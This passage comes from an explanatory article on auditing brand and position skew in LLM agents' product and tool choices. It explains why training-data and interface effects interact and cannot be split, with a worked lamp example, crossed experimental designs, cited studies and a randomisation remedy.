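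Matching words is very different from choosing a cloud service, and the effects were smaller in more realistic tasks. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o rated a security product 5.74 when the product ran on GPT and 5.62 when it ran on Gemini. Under the false identity, GPT-4o rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88.

VIBENCH did not vary the models' stated identity, but an auditor could. If Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more Amazon code after a system prompt called it an Amazon model, familiarity with Google's documentation could not explain the change. General loyalty to the developer seems unlikely to explain the skew for every product, since Parikh found that Google's models recommended Chrome and Google search less often than other companies' models did.

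### Why the two sources don't add up

An auditor might still try to divide a skew into a share from training and a share from the interface. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally good lamps, one from a famous brand. The auditor tests it with bare and full product descriptions, and with the brand names shown or hidden. The table gives the percentage of purchases that went to the famous brand.

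| | Name shown | Name hidden | Effect of hiding the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare descriptions | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Full descriptions | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| Effect of full descriptions | −25 | 0 | |

The skew can't always be split into separate shares for training data and the interface, because the effects of changing each can overlap. With bare descriptions and visible names, the brand is 30 points above an even split. Hiding the name removes all 30 points, which seems to trace the skew to what the model learned about the brand. Writing full descriptions removes 25 of the 30, which seems to trace most of it to the interface. The two reductions add up to 55 points, more than the whole skew.

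The mistake is to treat the causes as separate. Let N be 1 when the name is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and let B be 1 when the descriptions are bare and 0 when they are full. The table then follows from

share = 50 + 5N + 0B + 25NB

Showing the name adds 5 points under either kind of description, and bare descriptions add nothing by themselves. The other 25 points appear only when the name is visible and the descriptions are bare, which statisticians call an interaction. Assigning those points to one cause would be arbitrary, since removing either condition makes them disappear.

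The order in which an auditor removes the factors also changes how much of the skew each appears to explain. If the auditor hides the name first, the name appears to account for 30 points and the descriptions for none. If the auditor fills in the descriptions first, they appear to account for 25 points and the name for 5.

This interaction also appears on the log-odds scale, where the visible name adds 1.39 under bare descriptions and 0.20 under full ones, so it is not just a product of the percentage scale. Much as in this example, written descriptions removed most of the aversion to the field name `recipient_id` in the email tools.

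### Sensitivity to layout is learned too

Training data and the interface are not separate causes of skew, because a page affects an agent only through what the model learned. Being first on a list doesn't make an entry better, so a position effect is a habit that the model learned in training and the interface triggers. Parikh found that models favored the first brand on a list even before any fine-tuning.

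Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, traced similar sensitivities to a stage of training. They studied 32 biases, including the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction data, and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds.

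The patterns of bias grouped mainly by pretrained model. If the instruction data had caused the biases, models trained on the same instruction data should have resembled each other most. This doesn't conflict with Parikh's results, which concern brand choices and a later stage of training that Itzhak and colleagues did not test.

Both studies needed models with public training data or public copies from each stage of training. Outsiders have neither for GPT, Claude or Gemini. They can't count how often Google appears in Gemini's training text, or train a second Gemini on text that leaves Google out. Comparing Gemini with Claude is a poor substitute because the two also differ in architecture and fine-tuning. For closed models, researchers therefore mostly have to infer from behavior that a skew comes from training data, and different kinds of training could usually produce the same behavior.

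### Asking what would remove the skew

An auditor can look for changes that would reduce or remove the skew without knowing its origin or having access to the training data. In the lamp example, a store could reduce the skew from 30 points to 5 by writing full descriptions. It could also eliminate the skew by hiding the brand names, though buyers would lose information that some of them want.

A crossed design tests such changes by running every model with every version of the interface. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, uses this design to divide the variation in scores into four parts. Written for an agent's choices, the division is

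yₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

Here y is an option's share with model *m* and interface *h* in repetition *r*, and μ is the overall average. The terms α and β are the average effects of the model and the interface, γ is their interaction, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

VIBENCH uses a partly crossed design. Moving from single answers to projects raised Google's share by 24.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 4.0 points with the independent models. The 20.4-point difference between these increases is an interaction, which a test of projects with only one kind of model could not have detected.

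In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models in five settings. The models compared pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The setting significantly changed the preferences in 37 percent of 300 comparisons. Relative to its own average, each model favored richer countries more when asked the bare question and poorer countries more when writing the video script. An auditor who used only the bare question would have measured every model near one end of its range across settings.

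The average effect of agent software can be misleading when the effect varies widely by test or model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the software explained only about 0.5 percent of the variation in safety results on average, but its interaction with the choice of test explained about three times as much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the software reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found such reversals. These studies measured safety or task performance, so the same proportions may not apply to brand choices.

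The effects separated by a crossed design also don't correspond to where the skew came from. If every model learned to favor the first option, this appears as an effect of the interface. If every model learned to favor Google, the preference becomes part of the overall average and the model effect is zero. The relative size of each effect also depends on what the auditor chooses to test, since adding one very unusual layout makes the interface look more important. The results useful in practice are comparisons between particular cells, such as the same model with bare and full descriptions.

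If each run has about the same random variation, estimating an interaction as precisely as a single difference takes four times as many runs. An auditor who can do only a limited number of runs should therefore test combinations of only the few changes that someone could actually make.

With an open model, the auditor can also vary the training data and the interface in the same experiment. The auditor could train one copy of Qwen3-8B on text about the language-identification tool and another on similar text about something unrelated, then have both choose from lists that show or hide the tool's name and give a bare or full description of it. If the first copy favored the tool only when the name was visible, the training would be affecting its choices through the name. If full descriptions removed the difference between the two copies' choices, a marketplace could correct the effect of training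 without changing the model.

Blankenstein and colleagues tested a remedy that does not depend on where the skew comes from. A small model picks out the tools that can handle the request, and the software then chooses one of them at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the tool score from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position score from 0.422 to 0.079. Some skew remained, perhaps because the small model sometimes left out tools that would have worked. The remedy suits only interchangeable tools, because a random choice does not account for differences in speed and accuracy.
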